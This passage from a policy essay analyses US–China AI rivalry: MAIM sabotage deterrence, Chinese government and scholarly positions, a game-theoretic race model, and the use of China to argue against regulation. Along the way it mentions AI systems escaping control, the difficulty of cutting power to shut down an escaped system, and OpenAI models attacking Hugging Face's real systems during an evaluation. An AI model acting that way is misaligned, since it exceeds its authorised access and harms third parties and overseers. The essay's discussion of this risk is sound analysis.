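Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments turn threats of sabotage into a more orderly system, and they predict that states will make such threats anyway. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the system too dangerous to encourage.

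### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The comparison below draws mainly on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
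| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Warning | Missiles are visible in flight | Progress may be hidden inside a company |
| Identifying the attacker | Usually easy | Easy for a missile strike, often hard for a cyberattack |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| What keeps it stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to attack |
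| Loss of control | Weapons do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape |
| Shared understanding | Strong | Weak so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used MAD only to help explain the idea. MAIM involves no retaliation, so a government does not need weapons that survive a first strike. It also does not need to know who would attack it, since the risk of losing a project can deter it regardless. They consider American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme a closer comparison.

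This answers several of the objections in the table, but the most important difference between MAIM and MAD remains. Under MAD, leaders held back because striking first was futile. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic by making a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules.

The comparison with Iran is also limited. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran as a precedent, along with Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, but none of those targets could retaliate with a large nuclear arsenal, as the United States and China can. Hendrycks and colleagues also recall two proposals to stop a future great power. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war in the 1940s, before it had the bomb,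 and American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. The United States did neither, and the Soviet Union and China both became nuclear powers.

### Could a rival see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that mutual deterrence would bring stability in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained far more cheaply than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. They might also miss a more dangerous advance.

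The opposite mistake could start a conflict. Arnold imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly concluding that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Spying could also be misread, because an agent who copies files to check on a rival's progress may look just like one who is stealing the model.

Hendrycks and Khoja think there would usually be enough time, since by their account most projections put the period from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but their reply depends on their prediction that states will attack even without MAIM. If that prediction is right, agreed rules could prevent some mistaken attacks. But if neither government would otherwise consider bombing a data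 centre, persuading both to prepare for it could make a mistaken attack more likely.

### Is the red line clear?

A red line is an act that a government says it will not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, objects that AI would take over research gradually. If AI systems did half of a company's research in spring and two-thirds by autumn, it would be hard to say when the company crossed the line. A country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

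Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a country would notice if its power went out, so the uncertainty in that example is mostly about the response. With AI, a country may also be unsure whether its rival has done anything forbidden.

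MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres. Other countries could monitor a factory or a large data centre more easily than the work of an AI researcher. A serious drawback is that this line would hold back advanced AI in general, including uses that most people want.

### Would sabotage work?

Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. An AI company might recover from sabotage more easily than Iran did. Its engineers could return to an earlier saved version of the model if hackers spoiled a training run, or continue in another data centre if one burned down. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

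Even cutting a data centre's grid power might not shut it down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. The paper examines how American authorities could shut down an escaped AI system, but a foreign attacker would face the same obstacle.

Defenders of MAIM can accept that sabotage would only delay a rival's AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that early attacks would show how seriously a state took the danger and would force the rival to divert money and time from research to defence. They also expect the threat of sabotage to steer developers away from the riskiest methods.

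Delay may be a weak deterrent, though. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. A government that badly wants superintelligence may as well try to build it, because the worst likely result is about the same as the result of complying. To deter that government, its rival would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, such as its power stations or armed forces. MIRI calls this a move from denial, which makes an act fail, to punishment, which inflicts harm in response even if the act succeeds. The move would make MAIM a stronger deterrent, but also a much more dangerous one.

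### The incentive to strike early

A government that expects to fall behind for good might attack early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it counts permanent defeat as a loss of 100 and expects retaliation for an attack on its rival's data centres to cause a loss of 20. If the attack has an even chance of preventing defeat, it is worth making once the government thinks defeat is otherwise more than 40% likely.

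Now suppose the rival is moving its computers into bunkers, so that next year an attack will have only a one-in-four chance of working. The threshold will then be 80%. A government that puts the danger at 60% would attack this year but not next year. It has to decide now, although waiting might show that its fears were mistaken. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja do not want states to fortify their AI projects.

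Fear of an attack can also provoke one. If Washington believes Beijing is about to attack US data centres, it has a reason to strike first at whatever Beijing would use to do so, and Beijing can work this out. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The main restraint is fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. But China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and American leaders, expecting this, might dismiss China's threats as a bluff.

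Deterrence depends as much on what leaders believe about AI as on the technology itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first favoured a more aggressive American response. Leaders who held this belief would therefore be readier to strike, which would make MAIM's threats more believable.

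### How likely is it to slow AI?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, December 2025) divides the prediction into three steps, assuming that the United States is ahead. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China will attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

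The same estimates give a 17% chance that China carries out such attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The result could be a major war, or a race that continues under repeated sabotage. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. Still, anyone who recommends MAIM because it might slow AI should consider the 17% as well as the 25%.

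Some RAND researchers would rather make an attack on AI projects pointless. Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's projects, while the United States disperses and protects its own and avoids falling far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient American AI industry and defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

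Mazarr believes superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. Resilience looks safer than MAIM if he is right, but worse if AI that improves itself could give one country a large lead within months, because protected data centres would leave the rival with fewer ways to stop the project short of war. It would also be dangerous while a country was still building its defences, as the bunker example shows.

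### What deterrence requires of dialogue

MAIM requires the two governments to communicate, even if they are not friendly. Officials would have to tell each other which kinds of AI research they considered intolerable, and keep revising the list as the technology changed. They could do this in the planned AI talks. Red lines have to be understood before anything goes wrong, so the incident channel, which governments would use afterward, serves a different purpose.

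Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence would lead to firmer agreements. A government that feared sabotage might accept inspections to prove that its data centres were harmless, and inspections would make it possible to enforce limits. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat is supposed to persuade the rival to allow inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell whether the rival has done what the threat is meant to prevent. This problem might be easier to solve with MIRI's earlier red line, because satellites can detect a large construction site without the owner's permission.

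MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. If a foreign government can easily enter an AI company's network to watch or disrupt a project, it can probably steal the model too, and criminals might also be able to. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, whereas supporters of an American lead want nearly the opposite.

### How to tell whether deterrence exists

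A lack of attacks proves little about deterrence, because it could mean either that both governments fear sabotage or that neither has given it much thought. Mazarr's account from early 2026 fits the second explanation better. American officials assumed they would stay ahead, and most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest with no imminent defeat.

Better evidence would be a government threatening to attack a particular kind of project and its rival delaying or shrinking such a project because of the threat. The rival's motive would be hard to establish. Delaney points out that an American government might present a retreat under threat as caution about safety, and companies can slow down for safety reasons without being threatened. Internal documents or an unexpected offer of inspections would help to distinguish deterrence from voluntary caution.

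Evidence against MAIM would be easier to recognise. MAIM's prediction would fail if one country ran fully automated AI research for months and the other did nothing, despite knowing about the research and believing it threatened its own survival. It would also fail if sabotage led to reprisals and a faster race in protected data centres.

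## The view from China

Each view so far depends on a guess about Beijing: that it might hold back if America did, accept a deal once it was losing, or sabotage an American superintelligence. Chinese officials and scholars have written a good deal about what they want, and their writing only partly matches these guesses.

### What the government asks for

The broadest official text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at a conference in Shanghai that July. Most of its 13 points concern development. The ministry wants countries to share data and open-source software, build data centres and help poorer states use AI. It also wants them to "reduce and remove technology barriers", a description that fits American chip controls. It wants the United Nations to be the main place for making rules. Only the tenth point is mainly about safety. In it,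 the ministry proposes risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, testing, and information sharing for emergencies.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. A year later, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) announced its founding in Shanghai and presented it as a response to the Global South. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers support the claim, made in all these texts, that every country has a right to develop AI and no country may restrict access to the means of doing so.

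One of the four main points in Xi's speech was safety. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", and later for measures to "forestall loss of control". Under the same point he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Beijing has long made this complaint about American export controls, which it regards as an attempt to hold China back.

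Chinese officials ask Washington above all to treat them as equals, which they express as "respect, fairness and reciprocity". On 28 September the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, applied this phrase to the new AI dialogue, which he called integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Four days earlier, Xi had told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese account quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

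"Strategic stability" usually means that neither side in a nuclear standoff would gain by striking first. Chinese officials use the phrase for the whole US–China relationship. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi discussed trade, drugs, migrants, online fraud, AI and Taiwan under that heading (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). China's delegation to the first AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had also reflected this treatment of AI as part of the wider relationship. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the foreign ministry's North America department led the delegation, with the technology agencies in support, and compares the arrangement to earlier climate talks.

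The comparison is only partly reassuring, since China broke off climate talks in 2022 over Taiwan. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that governments must insulate AI safety talks from their economic quarrels. Beijing's approach makes that difficult because it ties the talks to the wider relationship. Calmer relations therefore directly help AI safety, but the talks are also easy to cancel.

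### What "under human control" covers

Xi's words do not prove that he fears a misaligned superintelligence. "Controllability" has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, and DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that the term's meaning varies widely and can include political control and cybersecurity. The Chinese word *anquan* is also ambiguous, because it means both safety and security.

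The domestic rules of 2025 mostly deal with familiar dangers. In February that year Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, that AI safety was part of national security. The session placed it alongside disaster prevention and food and drug safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing group Concordia AI. The same week the party and government published a revised National Emergency Response Plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full. Under the plan, officials are to monitor AI safety, along with earthquakes, epidemics and unusual financial activity. But AI is not on its list of emergencies, though cybersecurity and data security incidents are. Officials facing an escaped AI system would probably have to treat it as a cybersecurity incident. Two of the plan's general rules would then be important. Officials may not delay, falsify or hide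 reports, and they must respond decisively to unlikely but extreme events.

In September 2025, TC260, a Chinese standards body, issued guidance on AI emergencies. One of its three types of incident is harmful or illegal content, including hacking instructions generated by a model. AI Safety in China observed that the guidance did not explicitly address the risks of frontier models, though officials could later build on its reporting channels.

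Xi's July 2026 remark about loss of control goes further than China's AI rules, but he did not name any dangerous capabilities or say when a developer should stop. Some Chinese experts want the government to have the power to halt dangerous systems. AI Safety in China reported that a senior legal scholar had called for the central government to have authority to pause AI systems that pose existential risks.

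Even so, Xi's public position in 2026 was more cautious than Trump's. According to Stan, in September Trump called fears about AI a hoax and told the UN that America would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. Hours before meeting Xi, Trump said that his wish to leave AI alone was "China's position also". In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi said that AI must stay under human control.

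### What scholars want from the talks

Some Chinese scholars help the government write policy, though they do not speak for it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Cyberspace Administration, China's main internet regulator, drew on many leading experts for its AI safety framework. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Concordia AI collected several scholars' views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in AI Safety in China. Concordia AI works on AI safety and may be more likely to notice writers who share its concerns, so the collection is better evidence of the range of respectable opinion than of how common each opinion is.

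| Scholar | Wants | Rejects or considers unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Shared work on testing, joint or parallel exercises, a way to communicate about AI incidents | A sweeping framework for cooperation |
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua University | Detailed rules to back the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and more countries joining it | A total ban on AI in nuclear command systems |
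| Cai Cuihong, Fudan University | Mutual exchange of incident reports and testing methods, limited to high-risk problems | Rules that Washington defines alone, and a closed club of AI powers |

Cai also warns that governments could use "AI security" to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and the movement of researchers. She accepts that loss of control is a proper subject for the talks, but rejects a process in which American officials define the risks and Chinese companies submit to inspection.

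*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives the most detailed programme. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggests starting with the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, where US and Chinese interests are closest. The two governments could agree which infrastructure deserves special protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical working group and named emergency contacts in each government. She adds that the people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the authority to act in a crisis. A phone line between two officials would therefore do little good if neither could quickly reach an engineer.

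Xiao complains that the United States shapes most of the agenda and asks for cooperation on shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. She would like Washington to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting. But she also blames Beijing for not having publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives of its own. This unusually frank admission weakens her complaint about the agenda, since the Chinese government could publish one whenever it liked.

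Three researchers at Fudan put more of the blame on Washington in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They think that Bessent's focus on "non-state actors" at the May summit steered the talks away from what the two states do to each other, and that his plan to spread American best practices was an attempt to write the world's rules. They consider chips the most practical and easily checked test of both sides' sincerity. By that test, little had changed by November, when the presidents met warmly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

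The scholars also differ over who should govern AI. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States can lead the world to an effective system. It treats loss of control unusually broadly, covering nuclear, biological, financial and social dangers. Cai wants developing countries included from the start, which is closer to the government's position on the UN. The two governments could negotiate a deal more quickly by themselves, but Beijing would have to explain it to the countries it has promised a voice.

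### Are limits a trap?

Many American officials doubt that any of this will lead China to accept real limits. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)). Four people who attended the Geneva talks said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The Chinese government's summary also said its representatives had protested against American "restrictions and pressure" (PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*).

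The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives a deeper reason for the suspicion. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. On this reading, friendlier summits would not change Beijing's position.

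In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls that even the simple 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. He still thinks the statement showed that the two countries could manage risks while competing, and he urges regular high-level talks.

The usual Chinese reply is that suspicion of safety talks is reasonable. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China. Amodei's September call to keep chips from China lends the warning some support. Some in Washington have the reverse fear. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns that limits on American companies would let other countries catch up.

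Which side is right depends on the kind of limit. Suppose American models are seven months ahead. If both countries stopped improving their best models on the same day, China would have agreed to stay behind for as long as the pause lasted. If they set a ceiling at the level of today's best American model, Chinese companies could keep improving until they reached it, and the American lead would disappear. The 2024 statement avoided this problem because it restricted how the two countries use AI and left them free to build any model. Most of the measures Xiao and Cai propose also avoid it. They would help with accidents and misuse, but none would slow a race.

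### Superintelligence or a more productive economy?

The United States and China may not be in a race to build superintelligence, because it is not clear that the Chinese government is trying to build it. Its most concrete targets are for spreading AI through the economy. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative that called for more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The opinions gave priority to six areas, including science, industry, public services and government. Scott Kennedy, an American specialist on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races" where Americans see one. Sullivan said Chinese officials were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, which helps to explain why they found talk of misalignment abstract.

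The financial gap between American and Chinese AI companies also suggests that China's government is not determined to reach superintelligence first, since it could have closed more of that gap with public funds. In the Los Angeles Times article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion and that of leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market at $20 billion. The Fudan researchers cite a Stanford finding that private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States than in China.

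Other observers think China wants both adoption and frontier research. Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, argues that Beijing pursues them together and sees AGI as a capability the nation should own. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. The heads of its top AI companies have openly complained about the shortage. Xiao confirms that the companies have this ambition, noting that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently discussed AGI in public.

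Much of this evidence fits either explanation, since a country would spend little on superintelligence if it did not want it or if it could not get the chips. The dispute over Nvidia's H200 chip is more informative. According to reports that the Fudan researchers cite, by May Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China had chosen not to buy. The Fudan researchers blame American conditions, including that the US government get a share of the revenue and that the chips go through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering. Either way, China's leaders would probably have accepted the conditions if they expected the next year or two to settle the balance of power. Their caution suggests that they expect a long contest, in which depending on American suppliers is more dangerous than a delay.

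Most likely, the government's first aim is adoption, several companies are aiming for AGI, and officials are content to let them try. This supports Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, but that may change. Remler said that Anthropic's Mythos model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and Sullivan thinks Beijing's sense of urgency has grown. Such alarm could push Chinese leaders towards a crash programme. It could also make them keener on safety talks, because a country that puts AI agents into most of its economy has a lot to lose when they fail.

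## Whether rivalry makes developers take more risk

American developers might take more risks because they believe China is racing to superintelligence, even if it is not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the basic reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short mathematical paper from Oxford that works out how much safety a developer would give up to stay ahead of its rivals.

### A model of a race

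Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so taking precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster then depends only on that team's safety level. If it chose 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

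A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.2 ahead. To overtake, the follower must set its safety slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. If enmity is 0.4 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can accept defeat and expect a payoff of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, or it can cut its safety to just under 0.6, win, and expect almost 0.6. Overtaking is better, so the leader has to lower its safety until the follower no longer gains by overtaking.

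Suppose the leader's safety is s, its lead is Δ and the enmity is e. The follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e) if it accepts defeat and about s − Δ if it overtakes. Accepting defeat is at least as good when s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

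| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

People who want calmer relations and people who want a longer American lead can both cite this formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the risk is 75%, and either halving the enmity or doubling the lead cuts it to 50%.

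A policy may change the lead and the enmity together, which is a problem for both groups. The risk stays the same if Washington doubles its lead by measures that also double the enmity, or if friendlier trade halves both.

### When information adds to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risk when they know more about who is ahead. Risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities can vary twice as much as their safety levels, the paper's formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Without knowing where it stands, a team can't tell whether cutting safety would help it. If it learns that the race is close, it can see that a small cut might decide the outcome.

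Publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own when enmity is low and capability varies little. With both set at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50%, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

The United States and China cannot go back to not knowing who is ahead, because public tests show roughly how far apart their models are. The result concerns only that kind of information, so it is not an argument against sharing safety methods. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

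Adding competitors also raises the risk when capabilities are public. If enmity is 1 and capability can vary as much as safety, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

### Which rival matters

The model's percentages are not forecasts, and several of its assumptions are weak. It assumes that safety work always slows a developer down, but some safety work also makes AI more reliable and easier to sell. It assumes that a developer can always make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, but there may be no known way to make a very capable system safe. All the teams in the model agree on the danger, but a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would neglect safety even without a rival. The model also has only one race with one winner, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and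 can recover from falling behind.

The model also gives every team the same enmity towards every other, which matters a great deal for US–China relations. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could differ between teams. Suppose an American company leads, with another American company close behind and a Chinese company further back. The leader has to keep both from overtaking, so it can choose only the lower of the two safety levels that the formula gives. The numbers below are invented.

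| Situation | Safety level that holds off the American rival | Safety level that holds off the Chinese rival | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild commercial rivalry, hostile states | 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 75% |
| Mild commercial rivalry, calmer states | 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 | 50% |
| Mild commercial rivalry, friendly states | 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 | 50% |
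| Fierce commercial rivalry, hostile states | 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125 | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 88% |
| Fierce commercial rivalry, friendly states | 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125 | 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 | 88% |

Better relations with China reduce the risk that the leading company takes only while it worries more about Chinese competition than about its American competitor. That leaves room for diplomacy to help if commercial rivalry is mild, but if it is fierce, better relations don't change how the leader behaves.

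### Grace's objection to the arms race comparison

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubts that developers have good reason to race. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. That companies are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

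In the Oxford model, for example, suppose enmity is 0.4 and the rival has a 90% chance of building AI safely. Letting the rival win is then worth 0.54 to a selfish team, so it should overtake only if its own chance of success would still be above 54%.

The usual reply is that the rival may be reckless. If its chance of success is only 20%, letting it win is worth 0.12, and even a team with poor safety should try to win. Whether to race depends on how careful each side thinks the other is, and the two governments have little reliable information about that. Grace's argument is also about what developers ought to do, but a company that wrongly believes it must race will take the same safety shortcuts as one that is right.

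### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as a justification. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US–China race a dangerous fiction, partly because China might start racing if enough Americans acted on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that many of the people promoting the story stand to gain from it, through their investments or looser regulation.

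Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how OpenAI has cited competition with China when asking for government support. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules.

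Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups that stood to gain and had inside information exaggerated foreign threats. They also doubt that the US government has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on the chips China can buy.

Other evidence suggests that American officials took the race seriously. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials privately explained every move on AI as a way to stop China from winning the race. These officials were not selling anything, although Transformer notes that technology investors and the groups they funded helped shape their thinking. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two real and barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and another between the superpowers.

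Ó hÉigeartaigh's claims about Beijing's aims are better supported than those about Washington's beliefs. American companies can also face pressure from China whatever Beijing wants, because Chinese models a few months behind their own compete for some of the same customers. A friendly summit would not remove this commercial pressure, and friendlier relations could increase it if they gave Chinese companies access to better chips.

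### China as a reason to refuse rules

National rivalry shows most clearly in politics, where competition with China has become a standard argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, used the same argument in advertisements, and its chief executive applied it to state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

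Officials sometimes used competition with China to defend decisions they had already made. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But R1 had only just come out, so Trump can hardly have revoked the order because of it.

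The most important case began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google all backed a coordinated slowdown, as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of one. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He argued that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to Superville and Tang (2026) in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details.

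Trump also had a reason not to regulate that was unrelated to China. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". If he thinks the dangers are imaginary, he has little reason to regulate even if China is friendly.

Trump's explanation changed again on 24 September, when he claimed that China supported leaving AI alone and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). He was now using China's supposed agreement to argue against new limits, eleven days after arguing that competition with China made them unwise. His policy stayed the same while his account of China changed, so rivalry was probably not the only reason for it.

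The argument can also stop officials from asking how much a particular rule would slow developers down. A testing requirement that delays a release by two weeks is very different from one that delays it by a year. According to a critique published in Lawfare, the race comparison turns modest benefits of American leadership into absolute requirements and exempts AI from the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to other technologies.

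These cases show politicians and lobbyists citing China to argue against rules. Calmer relations would weaken that argument, but companies that dislike regulation for other reasons would still oppose it. None of the cases shows a company cutting short a safety test because of something a Chinese rival did.

### Laboratories that slowed down anyway

If rivalry left developers no choice, none of them would pause alone. OpenAI did so twice in 2026.

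In July, OpenAI models attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety evaluation. OpenAI then saw early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company announced in August that it had slowed development. It stopped reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards) on its newest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that.

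OpenAI also accepted lasting demands on its time and compute. Its new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must stop the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that work uses about 20% more compute when it is monitored. This resembles the trade-off between safety and speed in the Oxford model.

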